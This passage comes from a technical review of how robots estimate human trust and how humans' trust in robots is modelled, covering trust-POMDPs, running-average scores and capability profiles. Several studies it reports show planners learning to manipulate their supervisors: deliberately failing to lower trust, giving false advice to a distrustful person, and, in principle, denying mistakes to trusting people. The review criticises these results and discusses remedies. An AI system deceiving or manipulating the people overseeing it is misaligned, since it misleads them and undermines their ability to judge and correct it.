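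The third part predicts whether the person will intervene. Trust determines q, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with this object. The chance that the person does not intervene is S(q × reward for success + (1 − q) × reward for failure), where S is the same function as in OPTIMo. The rewards are the fourth part, and the participants knew them too. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a person who expects the robot to succeed 60% or 90% of the time.

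| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes | Chance of staying put, q = 0.6 | Chance of staying put, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The person's trust matters a great deal when the robot moves the glass but hardly at all when it moves the bottles, because nothing is lost if it drops a bottle. A planner that looks several steps ahead can therefore have the robot move the bottles first, while the person is watching and has little reason to interfere, and leave the glass until trust has risen.

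This model of behaviour fitted the online data only slightly better than one in which people's expectations never changed (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4). Because it also has more adjustable parameters, the fit alone is weak evidence that trust drives interventions, and the experiments provide better evidence.

In these experiments, Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" planner that ignored trust and handled the objects from most to least valuable, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. They tested both planners online with 201 participants, who watched videos, and in the laboratory with 20 participants and a real robot. The robot never failed. Participants filled in trust questionnaires, but the robot did not receive the answers.

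Teams with the trust-POMDP earned more in both settings. The difference was moderate online (0.4 standard deviations) and very large in the laboratory (1.5), but the laboratory figure is imprecise because each group had only ten people. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, nobody intervened on the can, and people intervened 71% less often on the glass.

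Trust rose by about the same amount with both planners. The trust-POMDP changed the order in which the robot moved the objects, so that trust was already high when the robot reached for the glass. Early successes raised trust more than later ones. When Chen and colleagues added this effect to the model, the planner moved the can second instead of fourth.

### When more trust makes things worse

Because the robot never failed, every intervention in those experiments was a mistake. Chen and colleagues then changed the model so that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting the robot try to handle the glass then has an average reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person takes it. Someone who expects the robot to succeed 60% of the time will let it proceed with probability 0.14, for an expected loss of about 1.1. For someone who expects it to succeed 90% of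 the time, the expected loss is about 6.7.

The planner responded by reversing the order and going for the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to stop it. Chen and colleagues next cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. In the new plan, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, trust must already be low, and the robot soon goes for the glass. If the person does not intervene, trust is probably high, so the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to lower it and reaches for the glass last, expecting to be stopped.

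In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored an average of −1.33, compared with −1.67 for a planner designed to maximize trust. The difference is statistically clear but small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Because all the runs were simulated, nobody knows how people would react to a robot that dropped bottles on purpose.

A robot that expects to break the glass could warn the person instead of failing on purpose. The arm in this task could not speak, and Chen and colleagues also argue that warnings may not work. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, for example, but drivers may ignore this after thousands of good miles. This is a fair reason to doubt warnings, but it doesn't make deliberate failure safe. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so it would no longer fit a person who noticed the trick. Someone who was fooled might reasonably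 but wrongly conclude that the robot can't handle bottles, and start doing work that it could have done.

### A planner that gives false advice

Guo and colleagues found another way a planner could use a model of trust against the person. They simulated a team searching 15 sites in a town for threats. At each site, the robot goes in first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but a person who meets a threat without it loses health. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to the trust score from the Beta model.

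The two models differ in what the person does the rest of the time. In the "disuse" model, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement, based on intelligence reports from before the mission. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research in which people behave this way towards each other.

If the robot is sure there is a threat and the trust score is 0.2, the planner gives false advice to a reverse-psychology person. With the simulation's weights for health and time, meeting the threat carries a penalty of 61 with gear and 110 without it. The person wears gear only 20% of the time if the robot recommends it, for an expected penalty of about 100, but 80% of the time if the robot recommends going without, which lowers the expected penalty to about 71. When the person finds the threat, the robot's advice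 looks wrong, so trust falls further and the next piece of false advice works even better. Because failures move the Beta model faster than successes, a planner starting from a trust score near 0.5 can do better by lowering trust than by earning it.

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues add a bonus to the reward whenever the robot's advice matches what is at the site. The bonus is 80/(1 + e^0.5k) at site k, about 30 at the first site and almost nothing at the last. In the simulations, the bonus made the robot give honest advice in most situations, as long as several sites remained. At the last site, the robot still gave false advice to a person with low trust.

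The bonus raised or lowered the average cost of a mission depending on whether the planner was right about the person. With an accurate robot and a starting trust score of 0.33, the bonus raised the cost from 768 to 833 when the planner correctly assumed that people would do the opposite, and lowered it from 809 to 763 when people used their own judgement instead. A planner that assumed disuse from the start needed no bonus to stay honest. It had the lowest cost of all (711) with people who used their own judgement, but the highest (878) with those who did the opposite. No humans took part, so the results don't show which kind of person is more common. A designer who doesn't know has good reason to choose the disuse model, since it does not reward the robot for lying.

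The disuse model would still allow some manipulation. People in the table-clearing task never do the opposite of what the robot's plan calls for, yet the trust-POMDP still learned to fail on purpose. A planner will tend to manipulate trust whenever trust affects its reward and one of its actions can shift trust in a direction that increases that reward. One way to prevent this is to change the reward, as Guo and colleagues do. Another is to prohibit deliberate failures and false advice, which also works at the last site.

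### Acting alone or asking for help

The arm in the table-clearing task could not offer the glass to the person, but the robot in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) can ask for help. It collects objects from grocery shelves in a simulator, and for each object it either tries alone or asks the supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. If it tries alone, the supervisor may interrupt. The team scores 3 if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupts and −4 if the robot fails. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% of the time when obstacles are in the way.

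Trust has only two levels in this model, high and low. The program estimated it from the behaviour of 33 participants, without using their survey answers. With easy objects, people almost always let the robot continue. With hard ones, they did so 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. The program's estimates rose with the trust participants reported in surveys, which supports interpreting the hidden quantity as trust.

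The planner has the robot try easy objects alone, but try hard ones alone only if the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. If the supervisor does not interrupt, trying a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average, while asking is worth 1. Trying alone is therefore better only if the supervisor lets the robot continue at least 80% of the time. The estimated probability of this reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. The reason for using a POMDP is to account for how each action affects later trust, but this effect seems to make hardly any difference to the rule.

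The robot uses its estimate of the supervisor's trust only to predict whether the supervisor will interrupt. Its chance of success is 75% with every hard object, and it would always try alone if nobody ever interrupted. It asks for help because it predicts an interruption, not because its estimated chance of success is low.

Mangalindan and colleagues compared the trust-aware rule with a planner that used only the average rate of interruption, about 18% for hard objects. That planner assigned a value of 1.02 to trying a hard object alone, just above the 1 for asking, so it never asked. Eighteen new participants worked with both planners. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware planner and 69 with the other, and participants reported more trust after working with the trust-aware one.

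Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with hard objects can repair trust, perhaps because it makes the robot look careful. In their model, the probability that a request moves a person from low to high trust is 0.13, but the standard error is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. When the robot succeeded alone with a hard object, the probability was 0.64. A robot that always asked a distrustful supervisor for help could never restore trust this way.

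### Explanations and body signals

Recent work has expanded the ways robots can influence trust and the signals they use to estimate it. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied what a robot should tell people after a failure. In an online game, 16 participants chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine in a hospital on its own or to drive the robot themselves. When a delivery failed, the robot gave a short explanation, gave a long one, apologised and promised to do better, or denied making a mistake.

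| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

These estimates come from few failures. Even if participants had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 across the four messages, so the order of the first two rows could easily be due to chance. But a planner that used the table to maximize trust would deny its mistakes to people who trusted it and give long explanations to people who didn't. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

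High trust also lowered people's scores in this game. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, while driving it by hand always earned 30. People with high trust nevertheless sent the robot on more than 90% of deliveries. They may have accepted a lower score to avoid driving, but they trusted the robot too much to maximise their score, as they had been told to do, and a message that preserved their trust would have kept their scores lower.

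Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, estimate trust from how people move. Fourteen participants held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a dangerous chemical. The robot varied its speed, its distance from the person and the height of its arm, and after each round participants chose which of two ways of moving they trusted more. Motion sensors recorded where participants faced, how far their heads moved, how quickly they reacted and how well their hand speed matched the robot's.

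A combination of three standard classifiers picked the preferred movement 84% of the time, using these signals and the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. That figure may be too high. Campagna and colleagues had only 210 real comparisons, so they created 630 artificial ones and labelled each according to the real comparisons most similar to it. They describe doing this before dividing the data for testing. If the test sets included artificial examples, the classifiers were partly tested on near-copies of their training data.

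The signals also meant different things for different people. One participant focused more on the task when the robot moved in a way they trusted, and another focused less. This is consistent with Xu's decision to train a separate copy of OPTIMo for each supervisor. These differences are a problem for a search robot that first works with its operator in an emergency, because it would have to start with an average person's settings.

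The robots in the two 2025 studies did not act on their estimates, but both groups plan to have them do so next. In 2026, Webb and Hunt proposed estimating search teams' trust in a robot from much the same evidence that OPTIMo uses. The signals have become more varied since 2015, but researchers still use them to estimate whether a person will accept what the robot does.

### Acceptance and correctness

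At the junction in the damaged building, a good estimate of natural trust could save the robot time by helping it avoid starting down a passage when the operator will stop it after two metres. But the estimate doesn't change the probability that the survivor is on the right.

The planners leave out the person's accuracy because their rewards don't depend on it. When a person takes the wine glass, they never drop it, and the team always scores 0. A request for help in the grocery task always earns 1, and driving the delivery robot by hand always earns 30. The designer also supplies the robot's chance of success and the penalty for its failures. Of the five inputs to the decision at the junction, these models include the robot's reliability and some of the penalties. They don't estimate how reliable the person is or whether the person and the robot make the same mistakes, and they assume the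 person always has the authority to take over.

OPTIMo's estimate of trust can fall even when the supervisor is right to intervene. Suppose the drone is steadily following the wrong coastline. Its performance score is perfect because its tracking software is producing commands. When the supervisor takes over, OPTIMo lowers its estimate of trust, although it would be more useful to infer that the drone has made a mistake. Interventions by people who normally trust the robot should be especially informative, because these people usually leave it alone. To use that information, the robot would need to estimate a second hidden quantity, the chance that it is wrong, and keep a record of how often the supervisor's past interventions were justified.

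Guo and colleagues' planner does not estimate whether the robot or the earlier intelligence reports are right about a threat. It normally treats the robot's own reading as the truth, so it assigns a higher value to high trust, because a trusting person will follow the robot's advice. When the researchers set it to treat the reports as the truth instead, it assigned a higher value to low trust, because a distrustful person would then follow the reports. They changed only this assumption and kept the same equations for the person's trust and behaviour.

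## Scoring a human operator by performance and predictability

A robot has to base its artificial trust in a person on evidence about them, most often their record. A formula combines the person's performance, faults and previous trust score, and the robot updates the result as they work. In the review by Vinanzi and colleagues, 17 of the 40 studies of robots trusting humans use the person's performance as an input. Fewer use the person's behavioural signals or predictability.

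Many of the performance formulas come from Yue Wang's laboratory at Clemson University and its collaborators. Wang (2017), in *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*, explains that people who trust a robot too much or too little give it the wrong share of the work, which lowers performance and adds to their own workload. Wang therefore proposes decision aids based on objective measures, and groups objective trust with trustworthiness. An operator's mistakes would affect a score based on such measures, but their seniority or confident manner would not.

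### One equation in full

Rahman (2025), in *Trust-Based Modular Cyber–Physical–Human Robotic System for Collaborative Manufacturing*, had people assemble LEGO blocks with a Baxter, an industrial robot with a screen for a head. A computer calculated the robot's trust in the person throughout the work:

T(k) = α·T(k−1) + β₁·P(k) + β₂·P(k−1) + γ₁·F(k) + γ₂·F(k−1) + w(k)

- T(k) is the robot's trust in the person at time step k, from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on the previous score.
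- P is the person's performance, which Rahman measures as the speed of their movements, using a motion sensor.
- F is the person's faults, such as picking the wrong block or attaching the right one in the wrong place. The robot's camera detects them.
- β₁, β₂, γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights on present and previous performance and faults, and w(k) is a noise term.

This is Lee and Moray's equation for plant operators with the roles reversed. The model is two-way because the computer also ran a second copy of the equation in its original direction, to estimate the person's trust in the robot from the robot's speed and faults.

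Rahman estimated the weights from the performance and faults recorded in practice trials, and notes that they depend on the task, the person and the robot. Lee and Moray could choose weights that reproduced the ratings their operators gave, but a robot gives no ratings, so whoever fits the equation has to decide what the score should match. The natural choice would be how often the person is right.

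Thirty people took part in three experiments, assembling three products in each condition. In one experiment, the computer calculated both trust scores and showed them on a screen in every condition. When it also spoke the scores aloud, assembly was faster and succeeded more often, and adding warning messages about the scores improved both measures further. The differences were statistically significant. However, the experiment measures the effect of the added sounds and warnings. It doesn't show that the equation accurately measures how trustworthy people are, since warnings based on a cruder score might have worked as well.

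The other two experiments raise a doubt about using speed to measure performance. When Rahman switched off the robot's safety warnings, people finished sooner but succeeded less often. The same happened when the robot's parts exchanged data quickly but less reliably. P would have risen in both cases while the quality of the work fell. Whether the score rose or fell would have depended on the balance between β and γ, that is, on how many seconds saved are worth one misplaced block.

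### Scoring predictability

When a robot works close to someone, knowing where their arm will be in a second may matter more than knowing how good they are at the job. Vinanzi and colleagues describe a model that Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch published in 2021 for this kind of work. The model's score starts from an initial value and then depends on how predictable the person has been, a weighting factor of at least 1, and a risk factor that is either 0 or 1.

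The robot behaves normally when the score is high and conservatively when it is low, adjusting its safety mechanism to match. Alhaji and colleagues tested the model in a simulation in which the robot had to reach a target without colliding with a person, and counted steps and collisions. The person was significantly safer, but the team performed somewhat worse, a loss the researchers considered justified.

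Predictability is useful for avoiding collisions but is a poor basis for deciding whether to follow an instruction. A robot can keep clear of someone who always reaches for the wrong box because it can predict where they will reach. But suppose an operator who can't read the map sends the robot right at every junction. After a few junctions, the robot can predict the instruction perfectly, even if turning right is correct only half the time.

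The opposite error may be more harmful. Another operator might agree with the robot's map all day and then suddenly tell it to turn the other way, perhaps because they saw a hand move on the camera. Their predictability score would fall, even though the instruction could be the most valuable one of the shift. The two-valued risk factor doesn't help much, because it can't distinguish a bruise from a crushed hand.

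In *Trust or Not?*, Hannum, Li and Wang (2020) combine the two kinds of evidence. In their experiment, a person and a robot arm carry a wheeled cart together, and the score depends on the person's movements, the pair's past interactions and the person's current performance. The score falls during the task if the person makes "false positive" actions, which might include a twitch that looks like the start of a turn. The lower score is meant to keep the robot from responding to such movements with a lurch that could injure its partner.

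Hannum and colleagues report that the robot assisted people effectively. Vinanzi and colleagues list the trust value itself as the measure used to evaluate this model. That is weak evidence, because the value can rise and fall as its designers intended without making the carrying any safer.

The review includes other predictive inputs. One group uses behavior to check whether the person at an industrial robot is the expected user. Another group steers a coal mine rescue robot using the operator's state, the robot's performance and information about the environment. A search robot could use both approaches, since one operator's record doesn't predict how whoever takes over at the end of the shift will perform.

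### Slowing down when the score is low

A trust score has no effect until a rule uses it to control the robot, and the mildest rules change only how the robot moves. *Robot-Human Handovers Based on Trust* (Walker, Mears and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that balances collision risk against efficiency according to its current trust in the person receiving an object. *Trust-based compliant robot-human handovers of payloads in collaborative assembly in flexible manufacturing* (Rahman, Wang and colleagues, 2016) adds a real-time display of the score.

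The most detailed version is in Rahman (2025), *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*. Rahman first watched 32 people hand a screwdriver to a robot arm. When the robot had been performing badly, people moved their hands more slowly, held the screwdriver at an angle to the arm and gripped it harder. They did much the same on their first handover, before they had any experience of the robot. Rahman then programmed the arm to behave the same way when passing people a tool during the assembly of a car's centre console.

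| Robot's trust in the person | Speed (share of the arm's maximum) | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 | in line with the person's hand |
| Medium | 0.6 | partly braced |
| Low | 0.4 | braced, at an angle, to reduce the force of a collision |

The same 32 people worked with this robot and with one that always used the settings in the top row. Rahman reports that the trust-based handovers were safer and more often successful, and that the whole assembly was more efficient. People also found the work less mentally demanding.

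This is better evidence than the LEGO experiments provide, because it compares a robot that acts on the score with one that doesn't. But the trust-based robot could never move faster than the other, so some of the benefit may come from caution in general. A third robot that always moved slowly in a braced posture would have shown how much the score contributed.

Rahman checked the companion formula, which calculates people's trust in the robot, against people's own ratings. When they rated their trust between 5.5 and 7 on a seven-point scale, the formula gave values between 0.8 and 1. The robot can't give such a rating, so the formula for its trust in people needs a different check, such as whether people with low scores later drop more screwdrivers.

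If the score is wrong, slowing down only makes the handover take a little longer. The robot at the junction in the damaged building has no such low-risk option, because driving slowly into the wrong passage still takes it to the wrong place. It could stop and ask the operator to look again, but it eventually has to choose a passage.

### Dividing control between operator and robot

Some systems use the score to choose whose plan the robot carries out. In a 2017 simulation by Mahani and Wang, listed by Vinanzi and colleagues, a human and a robot each plan a path to a goal, and the level of trust determines which path the robot follows. This is close to the choice at the junction. The score is a weighted sum that includes both parties' performance, so the robot compares its own record with the person's.

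*Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) divides control of a mobile robot between manual and autonomous driving, with the task of keeping the robot close to a set path between guide posts. It builds on the difference between trust and self-confidence that Lee and Moray found in plant operators, but replaces people's feelings with objective measures. *Incorporating Trust and Self-Confidence Analysis in the Guidance and Control* (Saeidi and Wang, 2019) uses simulated drones tracking a ground vehicle, and its two-way model includes the robot's performance, the human's performance and the human's self-confidence. *Mutual trust-based subtask allocation for human–robot collaboration in flexible lightweight assembly* uses two-way trust to help divide the steps of a LEGO assembly between a person and a robot.

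Performance in a tracking task means staying near a preset path, which works as a measure when the path is right. When volunteers in Chiou and colleagues' experiment left the path to inspect a hazard sign, a trust score based on this measure would have dropped, and the robot would have taken control from a person who was doing the job properly.

A robot can blend commands instead of choosing one. In the remote-control system that Wang describes, the operator steers with a joystick that pushes back, and the computer scales the signals between joystick and robot based on both the human's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the human. Changing the scale while the robot is moving can make the system unstable, so Wang's group uses passivity theory to prevent this. A passive component never puts out more energy than it takes in, and a system built by connecting passive components is also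 passive, and therefore stable. This keeps the robot from shaking or running away, but it doesn't prevent collisions.

Blending can cause exactly that. Suppose a pile of rubble lies straight ahead, and the robot has to pass at least 1 metre to either side of its centre. The operator steers to pass 1.5 metres to the left. The robot's own plan passes 1.5 metres to the right. Both routes are safe. If the robot gives the operator's command a weight equal to the trust score, and its own command the rest, it gets these routes:

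| Trust score | Where the blended route passes the centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.20 m to the right | clear |
| 0.30 | 0.60 m to the right | collision |
| 0.50 | 0 m | collision, dead centre |
| 0.70 | 0.60 m to the left | collision |
| 0.90 | 1.20 m to the left | clear |

With any score between about 0.17 and 0.83, the robot drives into the rubble. Blending is reasonable when both parties have the same plan and differ only in the details. If the operator wanted to pass 1.2 metres to the left and the robot 1.8 metres to the left, every mixture would be safe. When they want to pass on different sides, the robot has to pick a side before averaging, or at least check the blended route against its map and reject it if it hits something. Vinanzi and colleagues list a 2023 system by Zheng and colleagues that blends human and robot actions while the two carry an object past obstacles.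 It adjusts the weights according to how far the person's movements depart from the robot's prediction, and the researchers counted collisions to evaluate it.

### What one failure does to an average

A simplified version of Rahman's LEGO equation shows how a serious mistake affects any running average of this kind. With illustrative weights of α = 0.9 and β₁ = 0.1, and the other terms set to zero, the new score is 0.9 times the old score plus 0.1P, where P is 1 when an instruction turns out well and 0 when it doesn't. In this example, the robot follows the operator whenever the score is above 0.8.

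| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 |
| After 9 successes | 0.81 |
| After 20 successes | 0.94 |
| Then 1 failure | 0.85 |
| Then a second failure | 0.76 |

After twenty good instructions, one bad one leaves the operator's score above the threshold, so the robot still follows the next instruction. The score drops by the same amount whether the failure wasted half a minute in a dead end or made a colleague's robot fall through the floor. A single failure can lower a perfect score of 1 only to 0.9.

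The threshold should not be fixed. It should depend on how bad each kind of error would be, as at the junction. If wrongly following the operator is ten times as bad as wrongly overriding them, the threshold should be about 0.91, and a score of 0.85 is not enough. The score itself should not fall further, because 0.85 is already a low estimate of accuracy for someone who has been right 20 times out of 21. A single terrible outcome is no stronger evidence of poor judgement than a single trivial one, unless the operator ought to have taken more care.

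Designers can use the fault term to penalize serious faults more heavily. If a serious fault subtracted an extra 0.3, the score would drop to about 0.55, and the operator would need eight successes to get back above 0.8. The robot would be more careful, but it would also ignore a good operator on low-stakes questions. A separate safety rule deals with severe harm more directly. Rahman's LEGO robot, for example, slowed or stopped its arm whenever the person's head or hands came too close.

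Another reason not to read the score as the chance that the operator is right is that it averages over all instructions, including the many on which the operator and robot agree. If the robot is right 70% of the time, as at the junction, and its errors are independent of the operator's, an operator with a score of 0.94 is right in about 87% of disagreements, and one with a score of 0.85 in about 70%. If mistakes by the robot and the operator are equally harmful, the robot should follow either of these operators. It should even follow one with a score of 0.75, who is right in about 56% of disagreements, although that score is below the 0.8 threshold for following an operator.

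### Choosing the weights

The weight on the newest result determines how quickly the score responds to a change in the operator's accuracy. Suppose a tired operator's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. The expected score drops below the 0.8 threshold after four instructions with a weight of 0.1, and after 21 with a weight of 0.02. But a larger weight also makes the score more sensitive to bad luck. An operator who is steadily right 85% of the time would spend about a quarter of the shift below the threshold with a weight of 0.1, and less than a tenth of it with a weight of 0.02. No weight avoids both slow detection and false alarms, and the better choice depends on how suddenly people tire and how harmful it is to ignore a good operator.

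In the handover study, Rahman left out the term for earlier trust, so a fault affects the score for only two time steps. That suits a robot that needs to determine whether the person is ready to take a screwdriver right now. It would be a bad choice for a search robot, since the operator's mistakes at the last three junctions are most of the robot's information about that operator.

Averaging accuracy across tasks can hide an operator's weakness at one of them, even when the weights are good. Imagine an operator who is right 95% of the time about what the camera shows and 50% of the time about directions, and who talks about the camera four times out of five. Their average accuracy is 86%. A robot with a threshold of 0.8 would follow their directions at every junction, although a coin flip would be just as accurate. To address this problem, researchers built models that estimate each ability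 separately.

A performance score supplies only one of the five inputs to the decision at the junction, the operator's reliability, and only as an average. The two-way versions also track the robot's performance, but none of them estimates whether the operator and the robot make the same mistakes. The designer's choice of threshold implicitly sets how much each kind of error matters. It also settles who has authority, because it determines whether a score of 0.79 takes a decision away from the operator.

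### Replies and later changes

In the handover paper, Rahman defends the formula's simplicity by arguing that performance and faults influence trust most, and that adding more factors would make the formula more accurate but harder to use in a real factory. This is a fair defence for a robot that only has to choose between three speeds. But the studies behind it are about what makes people trust machines, so they don't show which facts about a person best predict whether that person is right.

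Methods for choosing weights have improved more for natural trust than for artificial trust. *Multi-Robot Symbolic Task and Motion Planning Leveraging Human Trust Models* (Zheng, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation to learn the parameters of a model of people's trust in a team of robots. This technique can work with little data because it picks each new trial for how much it is likely to reveal. It could also fit a robot's score for its operator, but someone would first have to decide what the score should predict.

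Other researchers have replaced the formula. *A POMDP-based Robot-Human Trust Model for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tilloo, Parron and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the cart-carrying study, uses a POMDP for handovers, in which the robot assigns a probability to each possible state of its partner. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* notes that existing ways of sharing control with a remote operator struggle when the operator and robot have different goals, and proposes a two-way trust model based on Kalman filtering, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements.

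Both approaches can record how uncertain the robot is about a person, which a single number cannot. A robot that only checks whether a score passes a threshold treats 0.8 after five instructions the same as 0.8 after five hundred, although it has good reason to check the newcomer's instructions more often. Rahman suggests a smaller change in the same direction, letting the weights vary so that the formula becomes probabilistic.

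Both of Rahman's 2025 studies use the simple version, and Vinanzi and colleagues find that fixed formulas of this type were still the most common kind of trust model at the end of 2023. Their advice is more about who defines a fault than about the mathematics. They argue that if a robot infers people's reliability from their errors, those people should help decide which errors are meaningful, and designers should consider how to let them contest the result. The volunteers who went to inspect the hazard sign, for example, would have had good grounds to contest their scores.

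## Comparing human and robot capabilities task by task

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single trust score with a profile of the trustee's separate capabilities, which the trustor compares with what each task requires. The model can estimate either a person's trust in a robot or a robot's trust in a person.

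### Requirements, capabilities and trust

The model describes tasks and agents using the same list of capabilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A task has a minimum requirement for each capability, and an agent has a level of each. The robot can't observe a person's level directly, so it keeps a range from ℓ to u and treats every level in that range as equally likely. Before it has any evidence, the range is 0 to 1.

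After each task, the robot compares the requirement r with the range for each capability:

- After a success, it raises ℓ to r if r is between the bounds, and raises u to r if r is above both.
- After a failure, it lowers u to r if r is between the bounds, and lowers ℓ to r if r is below both.

The range stays the same in all other cases, such as when the person succeeds at a task they could clearly do or fails at one clearly beyond them.

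Trust is the probability that the person meets every requirement. For one capability, the probability is 1 if r is at or below ℓ, 0 if r is at or above u, and (u − r)/(u − ℓ) in between. The model multiplies the probabilities for all the capabilities, which assumes that the capabilities are independent. When the trustor is a person, the model replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve.

Suppose the robot at the junction tracks how well its operator reads the camera and knows the building. Choosing a passage requires 0.3 in camera reading and 0.4 in building knowledge. Spotting a hazard sign through smoke requires 0.6 and 0.1, and picking a route back to the stairs requires 0.2 and 0.7. The operator spots such a sign, then picks a wrong route back to the stairs.

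| Event | Range for camera reading | Range for building knowledge | Trust to choose the passage | Trust to spot a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Spots the sign | 0.6 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Picks the wrong route | 0.2 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The wrong route halves the robot's trust in the operator's ability to spot signs, although the operator has just spotted one. This happens because the rule applies each outcome to every capability, and the robot has no way to identify which one caused a failure. The rule also reacts too strongly to single events, since one success was enough for complete trust. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues propose instead fitting the bounds to the whole history, so that the trust values come as close as possible to the person's success rates on tasks with different requirements.

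The robot also has to convert the model's result into the probability that the operator will choose the correct passage at the junction. The model assigns no chance of success to someone who lacks a capability, but with two passages even a guess is right half the time. If the operator meets the requirements with probability 0.44 and guesses otherwise, they choose correctly with probability 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72. A robot that is right 70% of the time should then follow the operator if both errors are equally bad, but it would override them if it compared 0.44 with 0.70 directly.

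### How well the profile predicts trust

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model on people's trust in a self-driving car. In an online experiment, 284 participants rated how much sensing and how much processing each of four driving tasks required. They then watched videos of the car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated how much they trusted it to perform the fourth.

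The model's average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for a model that estimated the similarity of tasks from their written descriptions and 0.280 for a single-score model similar to OPTIMo. The new model may have done better partly because it was the only one that used each participant's own ratings of the tasks.

The researchers tested the robot's trust in a human only in simulation. They gave an imaginary person two fixed capabilities, generated successes and failures to match, and found that the robot's estimates became more accurate as it saw more tasks. This shows that the method can recover a profile from outcomes when people behave as the model assumes, but not that two or three numbers can describe a real operator.

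The rival model, based on written descriptions, comes from *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). Soh, Xie and colleagues studied how trust carries over from one task to another, using a real household robot and a simulated self-driving car. In each setting, participants watched two successes or two failures, then rated their trust in the machine for the tasks they had seen and for others. For the household robot, trust in another task differed from trust in the observed task by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale when the two were of the same kind, and by 1.78 points when they were of different kinds, such as navigation after picking up objects.

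Trust also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people saw the car succeed at a task, their trust in it for that task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it for an easier task, and by 2.43 points from their trust in it for a harder one. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their rule for updating the bounds.

Soh and colleagues' models measure similarity using word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. On tasks left out of training, their best model had an average error of about 0.16 in both settings, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for a single-score model. But word vectors contain no information about what is physically possible. After the robot had steered around obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one model predicted sensible trust values of 0.61 for picking up a banana and 0.86 for going to the table,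 but it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

A robot could make similar mistakes about its operator. "Find the door on the camera" and "find the door on the floor plan" are worded almost identically but require different skills. Explicit requirements avoid this problem if someone can supply them, but nobody at the junction can reliably determine whether this choice requires 0.4 or 0.6 of building knowledge.

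### Assigning tasks by expected reward

Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, use the robot's trust to decide who should do each task. For each party, the robot calculates:

expected total reward = trust × reward for success − cost of using that party

The method gives the task to whichever party, human or robot, has the higher result. Its general version can include a penalty for failure. The researchers left the penalty out of their simulations, but they warn against doing so when people could get hurt.

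In the simulations, the human's capabilities were 0.55 and 0.75 and the robot's were 0.70 and 0.40. Success earned s/2, where s is the sum of the task's two requirements. Using the robot cost s/8 and using the human cost s/3. The robot had exact values for its own capabilities, so its trust in itself was always 0 or 1.

With these settings, the robot always keeps a task it can do, because it earns s/2 − s/8 = 0.375s, while even a perfectly reliable human would earn only 0.167s. When the robot can't do the task, the human gets it only if trust in them is above about 0.42.

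The threshold makes it hard for the robot to learn about the human. Suppose a task requires 0.5 of one capability and 0.6 of the other, which is within the human's capabilities but beyond the robot's. Before the robot has any evidence, its trust in the human for this task is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so it keeps the task, almost certainly fails, and learns nothing about the human. Ali and colleagues observed extra failures of this kind early in their runs. Their method usually recovers because easier tasks provide evidence. For each capability, the combined distance of the two bounds from the true value fell from 1 to a median of 0.25 after the human had done ten tasks, and to about 0.13 after 20.

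The researchers compared their method with random assignment and with a 2017 method by Tsarouchi and colleagues. The 2017 method gives each task to the human or the robot, whichever can do it at lower cost, and discards the task if neither can do it. Each figure in the table is the median of ten runs of 500 tasks.

| What the method assumes about the human | Method | Tasks completed | Share of the maximum reward |
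|---|---|---|---|
| Correct capabilities | Trust-based | 80% | 47% |
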